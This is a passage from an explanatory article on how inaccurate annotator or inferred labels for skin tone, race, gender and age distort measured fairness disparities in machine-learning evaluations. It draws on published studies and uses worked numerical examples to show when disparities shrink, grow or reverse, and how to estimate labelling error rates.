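The patients also picked their own category from a printed card. When a patient chose a light category, the annotators tended to give a darker one, and when a patient chose a dark category, they tended to give a lighter one. Cu and colleagues suggest that patients favoured the ends of the scale and annotators the middle. (The commonest self-reports, however, were Fitzpatrick type II and Monk shade 4, neither of which is an end.)

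In Cu and colleagues' regression, the slope on the self-report was −0.73 for Fitzpatrick and −0.82 for Monk. In the text, they call the outcome variable the annotators' score, but in the note to the results they call it the difference between the annotators' score and the self-report. It is almost certainly the difference, because otherwise the annotators would have rated patients 0.82 of a shade *lighter* for each shade darker that patients rated themselves on the Monk scale, reversing light and dark. With the difference as the outcome, the annotators' Monk ratings got darker by 0.18 of a shade for each shade darker in the self-reports.

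Even perfect annotators can produce a negative slope of this kind. Suppose ten patients all have shade 5 skin and the annotators rate them all 5, but five patients rate themselves 4 and the other five rate themselves 6. The annotators' ratings are then one shade darker than the self-reports of 4 and one shade lighter than the self-reports of 6, which gives a slope of −1.

More generally, if the annotators are right on average and the self-reports contain random noise, the slope equals minus the fraction of the variation in self-reports that is due to noise. Noise would have to make up 82% of that variation to explain the whole Monk slope. That is a large share, but the patients had no mirror or photograph, and their skin tones did not differ greatly. Noise probably explains part of the slope, and a real pull towards the middle may explain the rest. Separating the two effects would require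 a colorimeter reading for each patient.

Self-reported and observed labels can agree much more closely than this. In a study by Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues, trained experimenters assessed 52 people face to face, and their ratings of Fitzpatrick type had a correlation of 0.95 with the participants' self-reports. The participants covered all six types, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, and an experimenter who had heard a participant's answer may have been influenced by it. A constant difference between the two sets of labels would also not lower the correlation.

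### Dermatologists, crowds and a formula

Evaluators often treat an expert's label as the reference, so agreement among experts matters. For *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (2022), Groh, Harris and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge Fitzpatrick type from 320 textbook photographs of skin conditions. The researchers compared these answers with labels from two crowdsourcing companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, and with types computed from the individual typology angle (ITA).

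| Compared with a dermatologist | Same type | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| ITA formula | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

The crowds' labels correlated with each dermatologist's about as well as the dermatologists' labels correlated with one another. Some of this agreement came from filtering, because Centaur Labs counted people's answers only while they matched the quality-control labels, which included an expert's, at least 40% of the time. But Scale AI did not filter its workers this way, and their labels correlated with the dermatologists' at least as well. The ITA formula agreed least with the dermatologists, even though Groh and colleagues had tuned its cut-offs to match the experts' labels.

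A fairly small crowd is enough to get most of the benefit of averaging annotations. The average of three Scale AI annotations had a correlation of 0.74 with one dermatologist's labels, and the average of twelve had a correlation of 0.84. Doubling the number to 24 added only 0.02, and the correlation levelled off at 0.88.

Agreement is well below average on a minority of images. In a larger collection, the two companies' labels differed by more than one type for about 9% of the images. Groh and colleagues had the dermatologists label 70 of these. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.66 between two dermatologists and 0.32 to 0.63 between a crowd and a dermatologist. On 70 images where the crowds had given similar labels, both kinds of correlation were above 0.8. Groh and colleagues recommend sending the disputed images to experts, which is sensible, though the experts also agree less with each other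 on such images.

None of these comparisons shows who was right, because nobody had examined the patients in the textbooks. Weir and colleagues did have skin types assigned in person, and crowd labels matched those 55.8% of the time. Two of Groh and colleagues' dermatologists matched each other about as often.

### What "within one category" hides

Many papers report the share of ratings that are "within one category" because the figure is usually high. A high figure is easy to reach on a six-point scale, where two people who picked types at random would be within one type of each other 44% of the time. In the textbook set, most images fell in the lighter middle of the scale, so someone who answered "type III" every time would have been within one type of the first dermatologist on 76% of images and of the second on 71%. The ITA formula did worse, at 70% and 69%.

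A one-category difference can also matter a lot for the smallest group. The first two dermatologists were within one type of each other on 93% of the images, yet the first labelled 13 images as type VI and the second labelled 30. More than half of the images behind a model's reported error rate for type VI could therefore depend on which dermatologist the evaluator hired. When the two disagreed, the second tended to choose the darker type, doing so 103 times and choosing the lighter type 46 times.

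A more useful figure is the share of images that annotators place in different groups. If an evaluator defines "darker skin" as types IV to VI, the two dermatologists disagree on the group for 36 of the 311 images they both labelled (12%). Only disagreements that cross the boundary between types III and IV affect this evaluation, so a disagreement between V and VI does not matter.

Krishnapriya, Pangelinan and colleagues, in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments*, provide an even clearer example. Six people rated 1,871 police-style photographs of African-American men on a six-point scale modelled on Fitzpatrick. Although the researchers had corrected the colours and showed reference pictures for every category, all six raters gave the same answer for only 2.5% of the photographs. Their highest and lowest ratings were at most one category apart for 51.6%, and at most two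 apart for 1,604 photographs, or 85.7%. (The paper prints 87.7%.)

The researchers then used a program to compute ITA from the pixels of each face and convert it to the same six categories. The program was within one category of the raters' average for 73.7% of photographs, and Krishnapriya and colleagues conclude that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the program rated the men a full category lighter on average (4.2, compared with the raters' 5.2), and "within one category" counts a difference of that size as agreement.

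The gap has at least two plausible causes. The program averaged the bright highlights on foreheads and cheeks, while the raters could also look at the shaded jaw and neck. The raters also knew that they were looking at African-American men, which, as Krishnapriya and colleagues acknowledge, may have led them to choose darker categories. Cook and colleagues' results make both explanations credible, since their raters allowed for exposure and were also influenced by race. Without instrument readings, nobody can tell how much of the one-category gap comes from the program and how much from the raters.

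### Perceived race

Racial categories have no natural order, so two labels cannot be "within one" category of each other, but annotators can still disagree about where a category ends. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) examined four face datasets that all use the labels Asian, Black, South Asian and White. They trained a classifier on each dataset, so it would learn how that dataset's annotators assigned race, then had all four label the same faces.

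The classifier trained on the BFW dataset matched 90% of that dataset's labels but only 72%, on average, of the labels in the other three. For the classifier trained on RFW, the figures were 93% and 81%. The classifiers agreed most about faces labelled Black, with an average kappa of 0.78, followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.65) and White (0.62).

Khan and Fu suspected that high agreement on a category meant that the datasets contained only a narrow range of people in it. They collected small sets of 27 to 49 faces from eight ethnic groups. Agreement was 0.96 for Korean faces but 0.47 for Filipino ones, 0.89 for Gambian faces but 0.58 for Ethiopian ones, and 0.94 for Icelandic faces but 0.49 for Sardinian ones. (These scores are best compared only with each other. An ordinary Fleiss' kappa would be near zero for a set of faces that nearly all received the same label, so the researchers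 must have calculated chance agreement differently.)

A high kappa for "Black" may mean that a dataset leaves out many people who are hard for annotators to classify. A disparity measured on such a dataset may not hold for Ethiopians. More photographs of each person would not solve the problem, because the classifiers consistently disagreed about certain people across many of their pictures.

Khan and Fu attribute the disagreements to conflicting ideas of race among the datasets' creators. As evidence, they report that classifiers trained on separate thirds of one dataset usually agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different datasets. The average difference was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 in kappa. But classifiers trained on the same dataset also learn from the same style of photograph, which could produce a difference of that size even if all the annotators had the same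 idea of race.

Comparisons with self-reports show how often the guesses are wrong. The largest comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where staff used to record patients' race by observation and later began to ask. Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, compared the two records for 966,152 patients. The records matched for 95.1% of patients, with a kappa of 0.87. But 94% of the patients were White or African American, so the overall figure mostly reflects those two groups. Staff had recorded 58% of American Indians and Alaska Natives as White, along with 47% of Asians and Pacific Islanders.

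Two experiments used photographs. In *Registered report*, a 2022 study of how people judge the trustworthiness of faces, raters also guessed each person's ethnicity, sometimes from only part of the face. For *What is socially constructed about race?*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) showed 24 faces to 88 students in Japan, Sweden and the United States. The table gives the sensitivity, which is the share of each self-reported group that observers labelled correctly.

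| Self-reported group | Veterans' hospital staff | *Registered report* raters | US students | Swedish students | Japanese students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 97.6% | 91.2% | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| Black | 94.0% | 89.1% | 81% | 78% | 55% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 86.0% | 59.5% | 52% | 47% | 33% |
| Asian | 35.3% (with Pacific Islanders) | 79.9% | 92% | 93% | 87% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 31.8% | – | – | – | – |

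The student figures come close to a best case for labelling photographs, because Osanami Törngren and colleagues chose faces that earlier raters had found typical of their group. But they also offered "Mixed" and "Middle Eastern" as answers, which gave students more ways to answer wrongly. Students in Japan recognised far fewer of the Black faces as Black than students in the United States did, so an error rate measured with annotators in one country may not apply in another.

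It may not apply in another setting either. Hospital staff correctly classified only about a third of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, while students correctly classified about nine in ten of the Asian faces. The hospital's category was broader, its patients were not selected to look typical, and some staff may have entered "White" without much thought. The records also exclude patients who reported more than one race, who would have been among the hardest to classify. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, a 2022 review, cites a US health survey that found a similar gap between groups. Observers agreed with 98% of White and 96% of Black participants, but with only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

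Annotators can also agree on the wrong answer. For *SynPAIN* (2025), a dataset of computer-generated faces, two annotators matched the intended race for 93.0% and 90.5% of the faces. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on about 85% of the faces. The reported kappa of 0.92 implies that they agreed on around 94%, so they must have made many of the same mistakes.

### Perceived gender and age

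The same two annotators matched the intended gender of every *SynPAIN* face, for a kappa of 1.00. *SynPAIN* concludes that the gender labels are unambiguous. That is reasonable for these pictures, because they don't show real people whose gender could differ from the label, but the result does not predict how accurately annotators would label the gender of real people in photographs.

If 2% of the real people in a test set are non-binary, labels limited to "male" and "female" can be 98% accurate overall and still wrong for every non-binary person. An evaluator needs self-reports from enough non-binary people to measure the labels' error rate for that group separately.

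Annotators may also be unable to judge gender in the same pictures that a model is more likely to get wrong. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested face detectors on degraded images. In one dataset, crowdworkers had marked some people's gender presentation as "Unknown", and the dataset's creators had automatically put young people in the same category. Excluding the young people raised the detectors' error score for this group to 19.9%. The researchers suggest that the remaining faces may have been small or partly covered. If so, comparing only "masculine" and "feminine" faces would leave out many of the detectors' failures.

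Age is easier to check, because documents give a person's true age. In *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation* (Clifford, Watson and White, 2018), 84 people guessed ages from passport photographs and were off by about eight years on average. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (2026) reports that people, on average, judge young adults to be about four years older than they are and old adults about five years younger, and that AI systems show the same pattern.

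This pull towards the middle resembles what Cu and colleagues described for skin tone, but noise in the reference label cannot explain it here because the true ages are known. It matters most near the edges of age groups. If an evaluator compares people in their twenties with people in their thirties, overestimating ages by four years moves everyone aged 26 to 29 into the older group.

The errors also depend on who is in the picture. In *Your ID, please?*, a 2022 experiment with photographs of women aged 18 to 21, 78% of observers overestimated the women's ages by more than a year on average, and face masks and make-up tended to make overestimates more common. *Recognizing Age-Separated Face Images* (2014) found that people chose the right age group for 56–58% of Caucasian faces but only 25–31% of Indian ones. Indian participants did little better than Caucasian participants on the Indian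 faces, so unfamiliarity doesn't obviously explain the gap, though the photographs may have differed in other ways. Comparing older and younger people by guessed age within each ethnic group would therefore be less reliable for Indian faces than for Caucasian ones.

Clifford and colleagues found an even larger bias in people's guesses, which moved towards the age of the face they had just seen. If every annotator sees the pictures in the same order, the preceding face shifts all their guesses in the same direction, and the shared error looks like agreement. Shuffling the order separately for each annotator lets these errors partly cancel when the guesses are averaged.

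### What to compute

A useful check needs at least two annotators who independently label the same random sample, and reference labels for some of the same cases.

1. Cross-tabulate the annotators' answers and count how many cases change group depending on whose label the evaluator uses.
2. Compute a single-rater ICC for absolute agreement on an ordered scale, or kappa for categories such as race, with a confidence interval. Compare the annotators' average ratings too, and how many people each of them puts in every group.
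3. Compare the guesses with the reference labels. For skin tone and age, compute the average error with its sign, so that "too dark" and "too light" remain distinct. For categories, compute the sensitivity for each group.
4. Repeat these comparisons for each group and for different levels of image quality, such as lighting, face size and how much of the face is visible.
5. Compare the labelling errors on cases the model got right with those on cases it got wrong.

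Within a single group, where people tend to be alike, the share of exact matches and the average size of a disagreement are safer measures of agreement than the ICC or kappa.

| Warning sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Annotators agree, but their average error differs between groups | They share a bias, as Cook and colleagues' raters did about race |
| Annotators rank people alike but have different averages | Someone is using the scale differently and needs reference pictures |
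| Many disagreements fall on the boundary between groups | The measured disparity may depend on who did the labelling |
| Agreement drops sharply on dim, small or partly covered faces | Labels may be worst where the model also struggles |
| Annotators answer "cannot tell" more often for one group | Dropping those cases would remove part of that group from the test |
| Agreement is almost perfect | The sample may contain only people who look typical of their group |

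## Working out how wrong labels distort a disparity

An annotator who labels 90% of people correctly can make a real disparity look half its size, leave most of it visible, or make one appear where none exists. The effect depends on the sizes of the groups and on whether the annotator and the model tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

A label error is independent if, within each true group, it is unrelated to whether the model errs. For example, if an annotator carelessly mislabels one in ten lighter-skinned people, the model does as well on those people as on other lighter-skinned people. A label error is outcome-related if it is linked to model errors within the same group, as when a dim photograph makes both the annotator and the model more likely to err. Epidemiologists call the first kind non-differential misclassification and the second kind differential misclassification. The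 European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* warns that non-differential misclassification usually, though not always, makes an effect look smaller than it is.

### Why independent errors shrink a disparity

Let a model's true error rate be a for group A and b for group B. Of the people labelled A, a share p belong to A. Of the people labelled B, a share q belong to B. (With A as the group of interest, these are the positive and negative predictive values.) If the labelling errors are independent, the members of B who ended up in the "A" column have B's usual error rate, so each column is a simple mixture:

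measured rate for A = p × a + (1 − p) × b

measured rate for B = q × b + (1 − q) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × (a − b)

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues prove the same result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019). They write the factor as 1 − α − β, where α and β are the mislabelled shares of the two guessed groups.

With perfect labels the factor is 1. When p and q add up to 1, both columns contain the same mix of people, so the measured gap is zero whatever the model does. A sum below 1 reverses the gap, but this happens only when swapping the labels would make them more accurate. If the true gap is zero, the measured gap is also zero, apart from chance.

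Take a test set of 1,000 images, 100 of darker-skinned people and 900 of lighter-skinned people. The model errs on 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, a gap of 15 percentage points. The annotators have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples are invented.)

| | Labelled darker | Labelled lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned people | 90 | 10 |
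| Lighter-skinned people | 90 | 810 |
| Expected model errors | 18 + 4.5 = 22.5 | 2 + 40.5 = 42.5 |
| Measured error rate | 22.5 / 180 = 12.5% | 42.5 / 820 = 5.2% |

Here p is 0.50 and q is 0.99, so the factor is 0.49 and the measured gap is 7.3 points, less than half the true one. Nearly all of the distortion is in the smaller group's measured failure rate. A reader would think the model fails one in eight darker-skinned people, when it fails one in five.

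If the same annotators label 500 people from each group, they put 450 members and 50 outsiders in each column. The measured rates are 18.5% and 6.5%, a gap of 12 points. The factor rises from 0.49 to 0.80, although neither the annotators nor the model has changed.

| Darker-skinned share of the test set | Factor | A true gap of 15 points reads as |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 12.0 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 10.0 |
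| 10% | 0.49 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.2 |

Labelling errors distort results most for small groups, because mislabelled members of the majority can make up a large share of the people assigned to the group. Specificity therefore matters far more than sensitivity. In the 1,000-image example, raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the measured gap only from 7.3 to 7.9 points, while raising specificity to 100% instead would increase it to 14.8. Annotators who miss a few darker-skinned people do little harm to the comparison, provided they rarely label a lighter-skinned person as darker-skinned.

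An ordinary confidence interval does not account for this distortion. It reflects random variation in which images were sampled, but it is calculated as if the labels were correct. An evaluator who measured 12.5% and 5.2% on these images would compute a 95% interval for the gap of about 2.3 to 12.4 points, which excludes the true gap of 15 points. Collecting more images with the same annotators would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

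Shrinkage also makes any pass mark easier to meet. If the evaluator accepts models with a measured gap below 5 points, a model with a true gap of 10 points would pass, because its measured gap in this test set would be 4.9 points.

### An advertising audit that can miss real skew

Auditors of online advertising face this problem when they test whether a platform shows job adverts to some groups less than others. The standard method is to run two adverts at the same time for the same audience, which is half Black and half white. The auditor then calculates the share of Black people among those who saw each advert, and the difference between the two shares is the skew. Market conditions affect both adverts alike, so the auditor can attribute the skew to the platform's algorithm.

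Only a few US states publish voter lists that include race. Elsewhere, auditors can infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), an algorithm that combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. Its wrong guesses distort a disparity by the same arithmetic as an annotator's. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, applied BISG to North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black.

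Imana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, such errors always make the measured skew smaller than the real skew and never create skew where there is none. For example, suppose a platform delivers a job advert to Black users at 87% of the neutral rate and to white users at 113%, and delivers the comparison advert evenly. The true skew is 6.5 percentage points, but with the North Carolina error rates their equations give a measured skew of only 2.2 points. If about 2,000 people see each advert, the true skew is four standard errors from zero, but the measured skew is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so the auditor would report no significant difference.

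In simulations with an audience of 10,000, Imana and colleagues found that an auditor who ignored the labelling errors would miss the skew whenever Black users received the advert at roughly 74% to 92% of the neutral rate. Larger audiences narrowed this range. Labelling only people whose BISG predictions were more certain also narrowed it, but this leaves fewer people to target.

The proof assumes that the platform's skew depends on people's true race and is unrelated to BISG's mistakes. Imana and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that Meta's delivery system relies on detailed records of users' behaviour, which probably track race more closely than BISG does. But a delivery system might also use people's location, as BISG does. The labelling errors would then be related to the outcome, and the measured skew could be too large as well as too small.

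### True positive rates

Evaluators often judge a detection model, such as one that detects cancer in photographs of skin lesions, by its true positive rate, the share of actual cancers it detects. This rate excludes healthy patients, so errors in their group labels don't affect it. The shrinkage formula still works if p and q are the shares among patients who have cancer. Lamy and colleagues point out that these can be estimated directly from the positive cases.

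Group shares among positive cases can differ considerably from those in the whole test set. Suppose the 1,000 images show 10 cancers among the 100 darker-skinned patients and 180 among the 900 lighter-skinned ones. The model finds 60% of the cancers in darker-skinned patients and 90% of those in lighter-skinned patients, and annotators again have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. They label 27 of the cancer images "darker", but only 9 of those show darker-skinned patients. The measured true positive rates are 80% for images labelled "darker" and 89.8% for the rest, so the measured gap is 9.8 points when the true gap is 30.

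The factor here is 0.33, compared with 0.49 for the overall error rate, because darker-skinned patients make up 10% of the images but only 5% of the cancers. The annotators may also judge skin tone less accurately in images of cancers, for instance if a large tumour leaves little healthy skin in the picture. An evaluator who checks labels on a random sample of lesions would not notice this, because most of the lesions would be harmless.

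### More than two categories

With more than two categories, independent errors can enlarge some gaps and shrink others. In the next example, annotators using a three-category scale label a fifth of the light-skinned people and a fifth of the dark-skinned people "medium", and make no other mistakes.

| | Light | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of people | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| True error rate of the model | 5% | 10% | 20% |
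| Number labelled | 480 | 440 | 80 |
| Measured error rate | 5% | 9.1% | 20% |

The "medium" column now contains people from both ends of the scale. More of them come from the light end, so the column's error rate falls. The gap between dark and medium grows from 10 points to 10.9, and the gap between medium and light shrinks from 5 to 4.1. The gap between dark and light is still 15 because annotators put nobody in those two columns by mistake. If they also put some medium-toned people at the ends, that gap would shrink too.

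The distortion also depends on which levels annotators confuse. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* explains that when annotators confuse only the upper two of three levels, measured disparities with the lowest level can grow or shrink. The disparity between the two confused levels still shrinks, unless the labels are wrong more often than right.

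If an evaluator instead reports how much the error rate rises per shade, a pull towards the middle exaggerates the rise. Suppose annotators halve everyone's distance from the middle of the ten-shade Monk scale, so that the ratings run from about 3 to 8. A true rise of 2 points per shade then looks like 4, because the same increase in errors is spread over half as many shades. Random scatter in the ratings shrinks the estimated rise, and halves it if the scatter has the same variance as people's real skin tones. Annotators probably do both, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess without reference labels.

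### When annotators and the model fail on the same cases

The shrinkage formula can mislead badly if labelling mistakes are not independent of the model's errors. Suppose the model has the same 10% error rate on 500 darker-skinned and 500 lighter-skinned people. A fifth of the images in each group are underexposed, and the model errs on 30% of those and 5% of the rest. Annotators label everyone in an underexposed image "darker" and label everyone else correctly.

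The "darker" column contains all 500 darker-skinned people, on whom the model makes 50 errors, and the 100 lighter-skinned people in underexposed images, on whom it makes 30. The column's error rate is 80 / 600, or 13.3%. The "lighter" column contains the 400 lighter-skinned people in well-exposed images and has an error rate of 5%. The evaluator would report an 8.3-percentage-point gap for a model that treats the groups identically.

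These labels are 90% accurate, and the formula gives a factor of 0.83. An evaluator who assumed that the annotators' errors were independent of the model's within each true group would conclude that the true gap was 10 points. To find the mistake, the evaluator would have to compare mislabelled and correctly labelled people within a true group. Among the lighter-skinned people, the model erred on 30% of those the annotators mislabelled and 5% of those they labelled correctly.

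Overexposure can make a real disparity appear reversed. Suppose a test set contains 500 darker-skinned and 500 lighter-skinned people, and bright light washes out the faces of 200 of the darker-skinned people and 100 of the lighter-skinned people. The model errs on 30% of the washed-out faces and 5% of the rest, so its true error rates are 15% for darker-skinned people and 10% for lighter-skinned people. If annotators label every washed-out face "lighter" and label the rest correctly, the measured rates are 5% for darker-skinned people and 15.7% for lighter-skinned people, and the model appears to work much worse for lighter-skinned people.

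Both examples exaggerate how consistently exposure misleads annotators, but the underlying effects are plausible. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports that face-recognition software more often wrongly matched pictures of two different people when the skin in both was unusually dark or unusually bright. Krishnapriya and colleagues quote researchers who suspected in an earlier study that overexposure had made dark skin look lighter and shifted some labels by one or two Fitzpatrick types.

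Outcome-related labelling errors can also make a biased model look fair. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) show in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that, if the guessed group is as large as the true one, a model that meets an error limit on the guessed group can exceed it on the true group by as much as the share of members who were mislabelled. For example, annotators might miss 10 of a group's 100 members and include 10 outsiders. If the model fails only on the 10 members they missed, its true error rate for the group is 10% but its measured rate is zero.

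### How location exaggerates racial gaps

The best evidence that outcome-related label errors matter in practice comes from lending and insurance, where analysts use algorithms to infer race from people's names or addresses. An address is related to both race and income, and through income to the outcome under study.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 and 70. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. If an algorithm labels people by their neighbourhood's majority group, everyone approved is labelled A and everyone rejected is labelled B, so the measured gap is 100 points.

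In a second example, the lender approves members of B more often than their neighbours from A. B still has a lower approval rate overall because more of its members live in the poor area. The true gap is 10 points, but the measured gap is 46 because the algorithm labels B's most successful applicants as A and A's least successful as B.

Chen and colleagues found errors in the same direction in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants reported their own race. Labels based on the racial make-up of the census tract exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants. Raising the probability required to label an applicant from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse, and increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. The applicants still labelled Black lived in tracts where nearly everyone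 was Black, and lenders approved them less often than Black applicants elsewhere.

Imana and colleagues, by contrast, got better results with confident labels in their simulations, because they assumed that label errors were unrelated to the outcome. An evaluator who keeps only the faces on which all annotators agree relies on the same assumption.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, separate the two effects in one dataset. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, with average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. An algorithm then guessed each voter's race from their name and address. It was right about 74% of the voters it labelled Black and missed 35% of all Black voters.

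By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, the researchers gave every voter the average premium of their self-reported group and then compared the guessed groups. The gap fell to $1.71, as it would if labelling errors were unrelated to premiums. But when they used the actual premiums with the guessed labels, the gap rose to $3.42.

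The labelling errors were correlated with premiums strongly enough to outweigh the shrinkage. A likely reason is that the algorithm tended to label Black voters in mostly white areas as white and white voters in mostly Black areas as Black, and premiums differed between those areas. After adjusting for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with guessed labels ($2.27) than with self-reports ($1.74).

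In Xin and colleagues' dataset, everyone of the same age and gender in a postcode has the same premium. This is an extreme case, because the outcome is so closely tied to the location that the algorithm used. Annotators who see only a face don't know where the person lives, but lighting, image quality, clothing or hairstyle could play the same role as location if any of these affects both their guesses and the model.

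### How a poor measure of skin tone can make race look responsible

Even independent errors can create a false disparity if the evaluator compares two related attributes. Howard and colleagues showed this with a simulation based on the 345 people whose skin they had measured with a colorimeter. For each person, they simulated the similarity score that a face-recognition system would give two photographs of that person. The scores depended on gender, age, skin lightness and random noise, but not on race.

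The researchers then analysed the scores as if they didn't know this. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the people and, for each one, used a standard statistical criterion to choose which of the four attributes to keep in a model of the scores. The criterion rewards a good fit and penalises extra variables.

| Source of the lightness values | Models that included lightness | Models that included race |
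|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Photographs from various cameras and dates | 29.2% | 99.6% |

With colorimeter readings, the analysis nearly always identified lightness as the real cause. It also kept race 16.5% of the time, but this criterion keeps a single irrelevant variable about 16% of the time by chance. With lightness taken from photographs, almost every model included race and most left lightness out. The estimated effect of lightness also fell to 0.003, less than a third of the 0.01 that the researchers had built in.

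Race replaced lightness because, in this sample of Black and white people, it predicted the colorimeter readings much better than the photographs did. Race would be a weaker substitute in a more varied sample.

The scores were simulated, so the result does not establish that skin tone causes the disparities in real face-recognition systems. But it does undermine a common type of argument, in which an evaluator guesses skin tone from photographs, takes race from reliable records and finds that only race matters. The evaluator may get that result because race was measured more accurately. The opposite mistake is equally possible when the skin-tone measurements are good and the race labels are guesses.

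### Rankings made fair on the wrong labels

Wrong labels can do direct harm when someone uses them to correct a disparity. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested a re-ranking algorithm developed at LinkedIn, which reorders a list so that each group's share of the top places matches its share of the whole list. They applied it to lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians, using race and gender labels that other algorithms had inferred from names or faces. The reference labels were people's stated gender and the race that at least two of three crowdworkers perceived, so an error about race here means that the inferred label differed from the crowdworkers' majority view.

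For the chess players, re-ranking with inferred labels produced much less fair lists than re-ranking with the reference labels. One set of labels made the list less fair than the original. A name-based algorithm had labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. The re-ranking counted the 17 white and Asian men as Hispanic when it filled the top places, so the actual Hispanic men had a smaller share of those places than in the original list. Among the founders, all five people the algorithms had labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian.

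The results for the equestrians were better on average, and most lists were close to the one based on reference labels. But Ghosh and colleagues found that re-ranking disadvantaged Hispanic men, whom the original list had not disadvantaged. An average over groups can hide this harm, because a mistake about a few people has a large effect on a small group.

An evaluator who checked the new rankings with the same inferred labels would probably have approved them, since the re-ranking algorithm had used those labels to set each group's share. To detect the harm, Ghosh and colleagues needed a second set of labels that the algorithm had not used.

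## Estimating how often the labels are wrong

How much wrong labels distort a measured disparity depends on how often they are wrong and for which groups. The direct way to estimate these error rates is to get reference labels for some of the cases, called the validation subset, and compare them with the annotators' guesses. An evaluator who cannot get reference labels can estimate the error rates from how annotators disagree, but only by assuming that annotators make mistakes independently.

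### A random validation subset

The evaluator draws cases at random from the test set, obtains a reference label for each and fills in the table of true against guessed group. The reference label has to measure what the group label stands for, and whoever provides it should not see the guess. Random selection matters because cases whose reference labels are easy to obtain are often also easier to guess correctly. People who answer an evaluator's email, for example, may have clearer and more recent photographs than people who don't.

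If annotators recognised 90 of 100 members of a group, their estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%. A random subset may contain far fewer than 100 members of a small group, which makes the interval wider. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 health records would include about ten patients with it. If an algorithm found nine of them, the interval for its sensitivity would run from about 60% to 98%.

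A larger test set cannot make up for a small validation subset. *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* calculates that, with the validation data in its example, the margin of error could not fall below 2.9 percentage points however many people took the survey. Specificity accounted for 97% of the remaining uncertainty, because most people do not have depression, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. The same applies to a small demographic group, where it matters most how many outsiders the annotators put in it.

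### Oversampling the small group

The evaluator can sample people by the group annotators assigned them to, even without knowing in advance who actually belongs to the small group. Drawing half of the validation subset from each guessed group gives precise predictive values for both. Estimates of sensitivity and specificity then need to be weighted, because the guessed groups no longer appear in the same proportions as in the test set.

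In another example from Bhasin and colleagues, an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients as having a disease. Researchers check 50 flagged patients and 50 others.

| | Checked | Have the disease | Patients each one stands for | Estimated total with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (100) | 50 | 49 | 2 | 98 |
| Not flagged (1,000) | 50 | 3 | 20 | 60 |

The raw counts give a sensitivity of 49 out of 52, or 94%. The weighted counts give 98 out of 158, or 62%.

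The weighted figure is also much less certain than it looks, because the 60 missed patients are extrapolated from three. Three in 50 is compatible with a true share of 2% to 16%, so the algorithm could have missed between about 20 and 160 patients, and its sensitivity could be between 38% and 83%. Bhasin and colleagues' interval of 55% to 68% is far too narrow. An evaluator who needs a good estimate of sensitivity should check many more people from the large guessed group.

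For a continuous measure such as the individual typology angle (ITA), the cases to check can be chosen at random or mainly from the lightest and darkest. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* compared random sampling with sampling the extremes in simulations, and generally recommends random sampling. Sampling the extremes made corrected estimates more biased, and it made the results slightly more precise only when measurement errors were unrelated to the outcome.

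### Testing whether labels fail where the model fails

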